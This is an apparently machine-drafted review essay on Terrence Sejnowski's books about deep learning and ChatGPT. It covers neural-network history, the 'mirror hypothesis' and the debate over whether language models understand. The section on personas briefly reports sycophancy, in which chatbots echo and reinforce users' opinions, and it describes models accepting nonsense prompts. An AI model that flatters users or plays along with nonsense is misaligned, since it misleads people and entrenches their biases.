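# Terrence Sejnowski's The Deep Learning Revolution and ChatGPT and the Future of AI

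## The two books and the history of neural networks they tell

Terrence Sejnowski is an American computational neuroscientist, which means he builds mathematical models of how brains work. He has written two books on artificial intelligence for general readers, both published by MIT Press. *The Deep Learning Revolution* (October 2018) is a history of neural networks by one of the people who made them work. Its sequel, *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* (October 2024), is about the chatbots that came later and what, if anything, they understand.

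A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written instructions. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit pushes another on or off. Training changes the weights until the network produces the right outputs, in the hope that it will also respond well to cases that were not in the training data, which is called generalization. Deep learning is the training of networks with several layers of units. A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that learns to predict text, like the models behind ChatGPT. The prompt is the text a user gives the model before it answers, and Sejnowski calls setting up a dialogue this way "priming".

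Sejnowski started in physics. In an interview with the Salk Institute, the San Diego research centre where he works, he said that while doing graduate work on general relativity at Princeton, he realised the field would have to wait for someone to detect gravitational waves, which took 40 years. He had also been taking biology classes, and he retrained as an experimental neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School. He then took a job in biophysics at Johns Hopkins, where he began working on neural networks with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. According to UC San Diego's *The Brains Behind Today's AI Revolution*, in late 2024 he was president of the foundation that runs NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and had won that year's Brain Prize for neuroscience.

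The 2018 book has eighteen chapters, which run from the early days of AI through the main learning methods to their effects on industry and science. The February 2026 paperback lists the same chapters and a single preface, so its history presumably still stops before ChatGPT. The 2024 book has thirteen chapters, including one that retells the origins of deep learning and others on prompts, superintelligence and regulation. Sejnowski wrote it with the help of LLMs, and Publishers Weekly quoted him as saying it "took about half the time" of its predecessor. This is his own estimate, and the 2024 book is also a quarter shorter and covers some ground he had already written about.

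### Rules against learning

The 2018 book argues that AI succeeded when researchers stopped writing rules and let programs learn from data. In the older approach, symbolic AI, programmers represent the world in symbols and write explicit rules for combining them. Sejnowski recalled in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022) that for much of the twentieth century many researchers thought this approach was "the only game in town". He objects that the programmer has to foresee every combination of things that might turn up, and the number of combinations grows too quickly. His example in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is Blocks World, an early test scene for computer vision in which every object was a rectangular block, identically painted, under fixed lighting. Programs that worked on the blocks did not scale up to ordinary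 scenes.

Frank Rosenblatt was an early champion of learning. His perceptron of the 1950s had a single layer of adjustable weights. It compared the weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, answered yes or no, and adjusted its weights slightly after labelled examples. Rosenblatt proved that, given enough examples, this procedure would find weights that classified the inputs correctly if such weights existed. In their book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that they exist only when a flat boundary separates the categories, so a single layer cannot learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding layers removes this limit, but nobody knew how to train a network with several layers, and Minsky and Papert doubted that anybody ever would. According to Sejnowski, many researchers took this doubt as settled fact and abandoned the field until the 1980s.

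This is a little hard on Minsky. The theorem was correct, and the doubt was reasonable on the evidence of the time. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985), Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski themselves wrote of "a long history of failure" in the search for a general learning method. In his essay *Logical vs. Analogical*, Minsky defended the top-down method, in which the programmer starts from common-sense psychology and breaks a problem into parts until a machine can do each one. He noted that this method had produced many successes in specialised technical areas. A computer engineer made much the same point in a reply to Yuxi Liu's *The Perceptron Controversy*, writing that aircraft electronics, factory controllers and car throttles run on small specialised programs of the sort Minsky favoured. Liu attributes the decline of neural networks in the 1960s to the lack of technical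 means to scale them up.

The quarrel was also partly about money. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, Papert jokingly retold it as Snow White. In his version, an "artificial" sister wants the Defense Department's research funds for herself, and the two huntsmen are called Minsky and Papert.

By the 1980s the objections had become more technical. Sejnowski told TechTalks, in *What We Learned from the Deep Learning Revolution*, that the critics "had good reasons". Two of their objections did not depend on a commitment to symbolic AI. Statisticians expected a network with so many weights to overfit, meaning it would fit its few training examples but fail on new ones. Specialists in optimization expected training to get stuck in a local minimum, a mediocre setting of the weights that any small change would make worse.

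### The Boltzmann machine

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski's 1985 paper offered a way to train networks with units between the input and output. The obstacle to training them was credit assignment, the problem of working out which of a network's many weights caused an error.

A Boltzmann machine consists of units that are each either on (1) or off (0), with links that have the same weight in both directions. Every overall pattern of ons and offs has a number attached to it, the energy:

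E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ θᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the state of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, the first sum runs over every pair of units, and θᵢ is a threshold that makes unit i harder to switch on. The energy is a score for how badly a pattern violates the weights, not a physical quantity. Having two units on together lowers the energy by 2 if the weight between them is 2, and raises it by 2 if the weight is −2.

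The units then take turns. A unit adds up the weights on its links to units that are currently on and subtracts its threshold. The result, ΔE, is exactly the amount by which the energy of the whole network would be lower with this unit on than with it off. The unit switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

where T, the "temperature", sets how much chance enters into it. With ΔE = 2 and T = 1 the probability is 0.88. At T = 4 it is only 0.62. The chance element has a purpose, since a network that always moved downhill in energy would stop in the first dip it came to. Occasional uphill moves get it out. Ackley and colleagues started at a high temperature and lowered it gradually, much as a metalworker anneals metal. After long enough the network reaches an equilibrium in which the probability of any pattern depends only on its energy and the temperature. Physicists call this the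 Boltzmann distribution, hence the machine's name.

Learning means adjusting the energies until the network, running by itself, produces patterns about as often as they occur in the data. This takes two sets of measurements. With the data present, the experimenter fixes the visible units to a training example, lets the other units settle, and records how often each pair is on together (pᵢⱼ). With the data absent, the whole network runs freely and the experimenter records the same thing again (p′ᵢⱼ). Each weight then changes by

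Δwᵢⱼ = ε (pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose two units are on together 80% of the time with data and 50% of the time without, and ε is 0.1. The weight between them changes by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = +0.03, and the pair will coincide slightly more often when the network next runs freely. Once the two frequencies match, the weight stops moving. Sejnowski and Hinton called the free-running phase the sleep state. Without that subtraction the network would go on strengthening whatever it already tended to do.

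It is surprising that such a simple rule works, because the best value for one weight depends on all the others. Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, explained that the difference between the two frequencies contains all the information about the rest of the network needed to adjust a weight. Most importantly, the rule is the same for hidden units, whose states the data do not specify. In a network with three visible units, for example, the data might always have an even number of them on. If the four permitted patterns are equally common, any two of the units look unrelated, because all four combinations of their states occur equally often. Weights between pairs of visible units therefore cannot express the regularity. A hidden unit can, and the learning rule offers a way to train it to do so without anyone specifying what it should represent.

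The demonstrations used tiny networks. In one, two groups of four visible units had to agree on which of four positions was on, and could communicate only through two hidden units. Two on/off units have exactly four patterns, so the network had to learn a code that used all of them. It did so in all 250 runs, with a median of 110 learning cycles. With eight positions and three hidden units, it found the full code in 16 of 20 runs, and the median rose to 1,570 cycles. These simulations used a cruder rule than the one above: every weight moved by a fixed step of 2, and only the sign of the difference mattered. Ackley and colleagues called the algorithm "very slow". Hinton noted that big networks take a long time to settle and that the learning signal is the difference between two noisy estimates.

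They were also less hostile to symbols than the later story might suggest. They wrote that a general learning rule would not make rule-based models unnecessary, and that somebody would eventually have to connect the two levels of description.

### Backpropagation and a network that learned to read aloud

Backpropagation became the standard method instead. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it for neural networks in 1986, though Sejnowski fairly says that researchers "rediscovered" it, since others had invented it earlier. The network computes an output from an input, layer by layer. The program compares this output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Unlike a Boltzmann machine, the network doesn't have to reach equilibrium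 or go through a sleep phase. Sejnowski describes backpropagation as "much more efficient, though at the expense of locality". Updating a weight in a Boltzmann machine requires information only from the two units it joins, as seems to be true of a synapse in the brain, while backpropagation has to carry error signals back through the network.

Boltzmann machines later came back into use. Hinton and his colleagues removed the links within each layer and trained one hidden layer at a time, which by 2006 had made the machines fast enough to build networks with many layers. They could then use backpropagation to fine-tune these networks.

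Sejnowski's own showpiece from the 1980s was NETtalk, a network that used backpropagation to learn to turn spelling into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, tried both methods on the task but reported results only for backpropagation. English is a good test because it mixes regularities with exceptions. For example, "gave" and "brave" have a long vowel, but "have" does not. DECtalk, a commercial system of the day, stored the common and irregular words in a table and applied rules to the rest.

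NETtalk had no table or pronunciation rules. It took in seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one, using the three on either side as context. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, for the letters plus punctuation and word boundaries. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units that described the sound by features such as where in the mouth a speaker forms it. The original figures come to 309 units and 18,629 weights, though Sejnowski has since given the size as 200 units and 18,000 weights.

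At first the network gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After ten passes through a child's recorded speech, the output was understandable. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then trained versions of the network on the 1,000 most common words in English, which are also among the most irregular. The version with no hidden units leveled off at 82% of sounds correct, while the one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. They then gave the larger network a dictionary of 20,012 words. It got 77% of the sounds right before any further training and 90% after five passes through the dictionary.

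So the network learned the regular words and many of the exceptions with one set of weights, and much of what it had learned carried over to new words. This was strong evidence against the idea that rules and exceptions need separate machinery. But the percentages are for individual sounds, and if errors fell at random, 90% accuracy would mean a mistake in nearly half of all six-sound words. The network also started with some built-in knowledge, because the experimenters had chosen its 26 output features by hand.

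In 2022 Sejnowski wrote that NETtalk had shown networks to be a much more compact representation of English pronunciation than symbols and rules. That conclusion goes beyond the 1987 experiment, in which he and Rosenberg compared the network with a dictionary. The dictionary needed nearly 2,000,000 bits, against about 80,000 for the weights of the 80-unit network. But a dictionary is about the bulkiest way to store pronunciations, and it gets every word right. A fair comparison would have used a set of rules with the same error rate as the network, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not report one.

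### From backgammon to Go

Pronunciation comes with an answer key, whereas a backgammon player finds out who won only at the end, many moves after the ones that decided it. Learning which actions to take from rewards that arrive afterwards is reinforcement learning, and the method at the centre of Sejnowski's account is temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton published in 1988. The program keeps an estimate V of how good each position is. After every move it computes a prediction error:

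δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the estimate for the old position, V(s′) the estimate for the new one, r any reward received on the way, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, and one turn later at 0.60. With no reward yet and γ = 1, the error is 0 + 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10. The old position was better than the program had estimated, so it raises that estimate by some fraction of 0.10. Through updates like this, the final result comes to affect the estimates for earlier positions, one position at a time.

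Gerald Tesauro at IBM combined the method with a neural network that estimated V, and had the program play against itself. The program, TD-Gammon, reached the level of the best human players. Sejnowski presented it at a 2006 Dartmouth meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded AI. By Sejnowski's account, Minsky dismissed it as a mere game and, in his closing remarks, scolded the speakers for working on applications instead of general intelligence. He had a point, since a program that plays backgammon does nothing else. But he seems to have underrated how much the same approach would achieve with more computing power.

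In 2017 AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's leading Go player. Sejnowski puts the number of possible Go positions at 10^170 and the number that came up while AlphaGo played itself at around 10^10, so it cannot have won by memorising positions. He also says that AlphaGo used "the same learning algorithms" as TD-Gammon with a billion times more computing power. This overstates their similarity. Both learned to value positions from self-play, but AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible moves, and its value network learned from the final results of games rather than from the step-by-step errors in the formula above.

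That formula appeals to neuroscientists because something like it turns up in the brain. An unexpected reward makes δ positive, a fully predicted reward leaves it at zero, and a predicted reward that fails to arrive makes it negative. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal this same quantity, and their signals adjust the strength of synapses. Sejnowski has called temporal difference learning "the reward system used by real brains". His 2020 article is more careful and lists several other chemical systems that guide behaviour, for such things as surprise and negative rewards. The match with dopamine therefore covers one important part of how animals learn from outcomes.

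### Scale, and what an insider might miss

In the 1980s, none of the pioneers knew how large a network would have to be to recognise objects or translate a sentence. Sejnowski estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^12 times as much computing as training NETtalk. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, roughly ten million times as many as NETtalk. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of examples, so most of the remaining factor of 100,000 must come from the larger amount of training text.

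The objections of the 1980s implied that networks of this size would fail, but these networks worked. Sejnowski explains this geometrically. With so many weights, nearly every flat spot in training still has some direction in which the error falls, so training rarely gets trapped. Many different settings of the weights also work, so finding one is like looking for a needle in "a haystack of needles". The statisticians' prediction had failed, but in 2020 Sejnowski still considered it an open question why such networks generalize from so few examples.

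Reviewers liked the 2018 book and noticed that it mixes genres. *The Washington Post* called it "part history lesson, part textbook and part memoir, with varying levels of accessibility". Daniel Gutierrez, in insideHPC's *Book Review*, also thought it read a lot like a memoir, and noted that the NeurIPS conferences recur throughout. Sejnowski writes that he is telling the story both as a pioneer and as president of the conference's foundation. He reports remarks that he heard Minsky make from the platform.

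Sejnowski's closeness to this history affects what he emphasizes. He helped to invent the Boltzmann machine, which shares a chapter title with one other network, and he presides over NeurIPS, which has a chapter of its own. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* sketches the same decades but gives other people more prominence. Stephen Grossberg had a learning algorithm by the 1970s that could acquire new categories without losing old ones, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Teuvo Kohonen had network models of their own. That account also includes a second setback, in 1988, when the psychologists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attacked neural networks as an explanation of how children acquire language. Interest faded again until 2012, when Hinton and his students won the ImageNet contest in image recognition. By then the learning rules had been in print for a quarter of a century. Sejnowski's own figures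 for computing power explain this delay better than a history centered on the discovery of those rules and the resistance of stubborn critics.

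## The reverse Turing test: does a chatbot reflect its questioner?

By 2022 the extra computing power had produced programs that could hold a conversation, and clever people who talked to them disagreed about whether the programs were intelligent. In his mirror hypothesis, Sejnowski suggested that the intelligence an LLM seems to have may really be that of the person asking the questions. He posted the idea as a preprint in July 2022 and published it in February 2023 in *Neural Computation*, a journal he edits. He returns to it in the 2024 book.

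Sejnowski calls such a conversation a reverse Turing test. Alan Turing proposed the ordinary test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In Sejnowski's version, the questioner is being tested, because the model's answers reveal something about the person asking.

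The name "reverse Turing test" already had other uses. People often apply it to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, because a machine asks the questions, as *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains. It can also mean a game in which humans try to pass as computers. In Sejnowski's version, nobody passes or fails, and nobody pretends to be something else. The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023) confusingly describes a test in which the chatbot has to work out how intelligent the interviewer is. A model can reflect its questioner without judging how intelligent they are, and in Sejnowski's test the reader of the transcript makes that judgment.

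### Three interviews

Sejnowski starts from three interviews. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a research executive at Google, talked to LaMDA, the company's language model for dialogue. He made up scenes involving three children and asked what the children thought of one another. LaMDA's replies kept track of what each child felt, and he increasingly felt that he was talking to something intelligent. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at the company to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA agreed, and Lemoine concluded that it was sentient.

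The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender instead asked OpenAI's GPT-3 nonsense questions without warning it, including one about the second time the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt. GPT-3 gave a date. Hofstadter concluded that it was clueless and unaware of being clueless.

So a story that called for insight got insight, a leading question got agreement, and nonsense got nonsense. But three cases picked for their disagreement can't establish this pattern. Both favourable verdicts were about LaMDA and the unfavourable one was about GPT-3, so the difference might lie in the models. Lemoine's transcript also marks his questions as "[edited]", so readers can't see exactly what he typed, which makes it hard to judge how his wording affected the answers.

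The judges may also have had different standards. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes "credulous" judges, who have a friendly conversation and compare the machine with ordinary people, from "incredulous" ones, who probe it aggressively and compare it with an ideally intelligent human. Hofstadter was certainly probing, but the labels fit the others only loosely, since Lemoine and Agüera y Arcas both worked on AI professionally. A new panel of readers could help separate the two explanations. If they agreed that LaMDA came across as bright and GPT-3 as dim, the difference would lie in the transcripts, as the mirror hypothesis requires. Disagreement among them about each transcript would suggest that the difference lay in the judges.

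### Asking GPT-3 nonsense

Sejnowski's best evidence is a demonstration with GPT-3. When Hofstadter and Bender asked it for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It rejected the same question when the prompt began by telling it to answer "nonsense" to nonsensical questions. Hofstadter had therefore concluded too quickly from silly answers that GPT-3 lacked understanding. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, in which questions are usually followed by attempts to answer them, and nothing in the original prompt suggested that this dialogue would be different.

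The demonstration is flawed, however, because GPT-3, when allowed to object, also rejected the sensible question "How tall is an ant?" It may have been partly sorting the questions by how unusual they were.

Others had found both the trick and the flaw before Sejnowski. In July 2020 Kevin Lacker posted absurd exchanges in which GPT-3 stated, for example, that there are three bonks in a quoit. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied with a prompt describing a brilliant AI that says "yo be real" to nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tried a longer version of this prompt on 51 questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones.

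That tally is generous. It counts "How does a computer hard drive work?" as a success, although GPT-3 accepted the question only after the experimenter added two sensible examples to the prompt. GPT-3 had at first rejected it, apparently because every example that began with "How" was nonsense. The tally also leaves out eight sensible questions written to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including three about rainbows in Hawaii.

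In June 2022, weeks before Sejnowski's preprint, rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, used the same method to challenge Hofstadter in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating the ordinary from the unusual. He tested this with about 25 questions and also allowed a don't-know answer. When asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, GPT-3 answered that the question was nonsense. It gave the don't-know answer when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged its performance better than chance but "certainly not reliable".

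A commenter on rictic's post also used probability to make a good defence of Hofstadter. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so the chance that a given question is nonsense might be 1 in 10,000 before any warning and 1 in 3, or odds of 1 to 2, after one. If the model objects only when that chance reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the wording of the question has to raise the odds by a factor of 8 after a warning and by a factor of about 40,000 without one. A crude clue, such as two words that seldom occur together, could supply the factor of 8, but only a good grasp of bridges and countries is likely to supply the larger one. The warning therefore accounts for much of GPT-3's success after it, which makes that success rather weak evidence of understanding.

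Another commenter noted that the Channel question isn't nonsense. An asylum seeker walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours, and the authorities prosecuted him for it.

### Personas and the Mirror of Erised

According to Sejnowski, a language model mirrors its questioner by taking on a persona, meaning the character or role it adopts in a conversation. The model has learned from the writing of many people, and the prompt affects whose style it follows. Sejnowski told the Salk Institute that when he talks to ChatGPT, "it seems as though another neuroscientist is talking back to me". This is unsurprising, because a question in the vocabulary of neuroscience makes an answer in the same vocabulary more likely.

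Sejnowski compares the effect to the Mirror of Erised in the first Harry Potter book, which shows people their deepest desire but gives them neither knowledge nor truth. The comparison suits Lemoine, who seems to have hoped the chatbot was a person and concluded that it was. But it doesn't distinguish between the different things a model might reflect. For example, a chatbot that repeats an unintelligent user's opinions in excellent prose reflects the user's beliefs, but not their intelligence or style.

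Hofstadter is a difficult case for the hypothesis as Sejnowski states it. He won a Pulitzer Prize for a book about minds and machines, yet GPT-3 gave him idiotic answers. If the model reflected its interviewer's intelligence, he should have had one of the best of the three conversations. Sejnowski could reply that GPT-3 had only the questions to go on, and that Hofstadter made them foolish on purpose. That is a reasonable reply, but it would mean that the model reflects the prompt rather than the intelligence of the person who wrote it.

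The reflection of beliefs has since become its own research subject, known as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to go along with its user. Sejnowski saw this danger early. According to the Salk Institute's account of his paper, chatbots absorb their interviewers' opinions and repeat them, which strengthens the interviewers' biases.

### The test he proposed

Sejnowski also proposed a formal test in which raters would read a set of interviews and score the intelligence of both the questioner and the model. If the hypothesis is right, the two sets of scores should rise and fall together. The table below uses invented scores out of ten, with four people interviewing the same model.

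| Questioner | Topic | Questioner's score (x) | Model's score (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dinner | 2 | 3 |
| B | Dinner | 4 | 4 |
| C | Physics | 6 | 7 |
| D | Physics | 8 | 6 |

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages, both 5. The numerator is 12 and the two sums under the root are 20 and 10, so r = 12/√200, or about 0.85. At first glance, this strongly supports the mirror hypothesis.

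Of the two people who talked about dinner, the one with the higher score got an answer one point better, but of the two who talked about physics, the one with the higher score got an answer one point worse. These differences cancel out, so the correlation within topics is zero. The 0.85 correlation comes entirely from physics making both sides sound cleverer than dinner did. A real study would have to give every questioner the same topics.

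A test would also have to score the questions and answers independently. A witty question makes the reply look wittier, so one panel should score the questions and another the answers. This is hard to do properly, because an answer often makes little sense without its question.

A deeper problem is that a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Suppose a better model earned three more points in every interview. Its scores would be 6, 7, 10 and 9, each higher than the questioner's, and r would still be 0.85. The test could therefore give Sejnowski the result he predicts even if the model were more intelligent than everyone who talked to it.

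Anthropic, which makes Claude, published something fairly close to this test in January 2026, though for a different purpose. It had Claude read about a million conversations from one week in November 2025 and estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each side. The average was 12.2 years for both the users' prompts and Claude's answers. For software development it was 13.8 for both, and for help with everyday personal tasks it was 9.1 for prompts and 9.4 for answers.

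The averages match very closely, but the study has the same weaknesses as the invented example. One model scored both sides, and an explanation of a software bug is harder to read than a packing list, whoever asked for it. Averages can also match when the two sides of individual conversations do not. Years of schooling measure how difficult a text is to read, which is only loosely related to its author's intelligence.

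### Who chooses the persona?

The weak reading of the mirror hypothesis is that what a model writes depends heavily on the prompt and the user's skill. The strong reading is that the intelligence in the answers is the user's own.

The weak reading has experimental support. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each round, a judge messaged a person and an AI system in side-by-side windows for up to five minutes, then had to say which was human. Some models got a plain prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. Others got extra instructions to be an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, never ends a sentence with a full stop, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world.

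Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time with this persona and 36% with the plain prompt. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1, the figures were 56% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, so the judges weren't just guessing. The result also held up in longer conversations. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) adds a 15-minute version to the original results, in which GPT-5 with the persona prompt reached 59%.

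A few lines of instructions thus doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, and unlike the three interviews, this was a controlled comparison. However, the experimenters wrote the persona in advance, and the model played the same teenager to undergraduates and to online workers whose average age was 39, so if the model was reflecting anyone, it was someone outside the conversation. In Sejnowski's interviews, the same person set up the dialogue and asked the questions, so the effect of the setup can't be separated from the effect of the questions.

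The judges mostly weren't looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of their more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. The persona may have worked partly because it made GPT-4.5 seem less knowledgeable than it was.

Jones and Bergen considered whether the model or the people who wrote its prompt should get credit for passing. In 2025 they called this "a distinction without a difference". In the 2026 version they still hold that the models pass, but they give more weight to the models' failure with the plain prompt, which suggests that the models can't easily infer on their own what will seem human. This is the better view, and the distinction is crucial to the mirror hypothesis.

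There is also some evidence that practice helps. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations, and neither their choice of tasks nor their country explained the difference. They may have learned to write better prompts, or they may have been more skilled to begin with, as early adopters often are. Either explanation is consistent with Sejnowski's comparison of chatbots to bicycles, which are wonderful for people who can ride them.

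### The strong reading

If the apparent intelligence were all the user's, it should make little difference which model the user talked to. Nonsense questions are now a good way to check this, because testers can put the same ones to many models. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reported on one such test, BullshitBench. Until the second half of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time. Then new Claude models began to object to more than 70% of them, and later to more than 90%, while GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to object. Since the questions were the same, the difference must come from the models.

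Greater ability does not automatically bring this improvement. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that even models trained to reason step by step fail on unanswerable questions. That supports part of Sejnowski's case against Hofstadter, because a very capable model can still play along with a silly question. But it also means that playing along is a trait of particular models, which their makers can change, and not something a chatbot must do because it mirrors its questioner.

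The strong reading is even harder to defend when the user could not have produced the answer. In Anthropic's January figures, Claude estimated that users could have done the task themselves in 88% of conversations, and in 82% of those about software. Claude was guessing from transcripts alone, but its estimates leave a sizeable minority of cases in which the user had nothing for the model to reflect.

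Mathematics is a much clearer case. In 2026 AI models settled conjectures that had been unsolved for decades. Nobody had the proofs beforehand, including the people who typed the prompts. People still chose the problems and recognised good answers, as a defender of the mirror hypothesis could point out. That is a real contribution, but they deserve no more credit for the proofs than a teacher who sets a hard problem deserves for a student's solution.

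## Whether language models understand, and what Sejnowski says they lack

Some of a chatbot's cleverness may come from the people whose writing it learned from, not just from its user. Sejnowski calls it a common misconception that LLMs merely parrot their training text, as critics often say. He argues that an LLM trains on far more text than its weights could hold, so it must form a compact internal representation of the text. That representation lets it answer new questions with new sentences.

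He illustrates this with AlphaGo. The Go positions it met while playing itself were a minute fraction of all the possible ones:

10^10 / 10^170 = 10^(10 − 170) = 10^−160

The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so this fraction is like one atom in a universe where every atom contains another universe of atoms. The fraction exaggerates the feat, because sensible play never reaches most of those positions. Sejnowski similarly says that real games occupy a small, structured part of the possibilities, and that learning finds the structure. AlphaGo still had to play well in positions it had never met, but it had two advantages that text does not offer: exact rules for searching ahead, and a clear win or loss at the end of every game.

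His other example is a picture of a sunset on Mars made by DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He says that making it required generalizing from sunsets on Earth. But the sky around the setting Sun looks blue on Mars, so a network that only combined an earthly sunset with red rocks would produce a new picture with the wrong sky color.

### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, measured storage directly by training small models on random strings, which have no structure to learn. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. If this holds for larger models, GPT-3's 175 billion weights could store 630 billion bits. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it had room for 2.1 bits per token. Very well compressed English needs perhaps 4 bits per token. GPT-3 could have held about half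 its training text if it had stored nothing else, which is closer to holding all of it than Sejnowski implies. His argument is much stronger for later models. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model had 8 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it had room for only about 0.002 bits per token.

So a modern LLM can't be a recording of its training text, but it can contain recordings of parts of it. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave the model GPT-J the openings of passages from its training data and estimated that it had memorised at least 1% of the data word for word. Larger models memorised more, and repeated passages were the most likely to be memorised. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, tested a larger Llama model on the first Harry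 Potter book, from which Sejnowski took his mirror. The model had memorised 42% of the book well enough to reproduce short passages more than half the time.

The bigger problem is that a model that can't store its text only has to summarise it, and a crude summary would be enough. A table of which words tend to follow which is much smaller than the text it was made from. It can generate new sentences, but nobody thinks it understands them.

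Sejnowski also relies too much on limited capacity to explain generalization. He writes that a network with too many weights for its data will overfit, but later in the same paper he rejects this old prediction by statisticians. He is right to reject it, so a lack of room to memorize the data can't fully explain why networks generalize.

### What the next word requires

His better argument is about prediction. In an excerpt from the 2024 book, Sejnowski, in *Are brains and AI converging?*, writes that predicting the next word well requires internal models of how sentences work and what their words mean. Training penalises a model by

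loss = −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a story says that a trophy would not go into a suitcase because the suitcase was too "small". A model that knows only that a word for size is due might split its bet between "small" and "big", for a loss of 0.69. One that represents which object goes inside which might give "small" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Over trillions of words, training favours whatever arrangement of weights makes such gains.

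In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system can't learn meaning by predicting words alone, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagine an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never encountered a stick or a bear. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) accordingly describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Sejnowski's point about storage doesn't answer this argument, which applies even if models haven't memorised text.

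Other critics point to failures of neural networks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that these networks are unreliable on cases that differ from their training examples. He described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. For *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models analogy puzzles made of letters, then repeated the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that GPT-4 could solve the shuffled puzzles when allowed to run code to count letters, which suggests that it had grasped the analogy but miscounted the letters.

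Yann LeCun, who helped invent modern image recognition, holds a similar view to Marcus. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". People are easy to fool, as ELIZA showed in the 1960s, but that is only a reason to distrust impressions from conversation. Researchers can now look inside the models instead.

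Sejnowski cites one such experiment, in which a network learned the board game Othello, though he describes it loosely. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on lists of moves and never showed it a board, yet they could read the state of the board from the activity of its hidden units. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. It also played legally in openings they had left out of its training, so it had not just memorised games.

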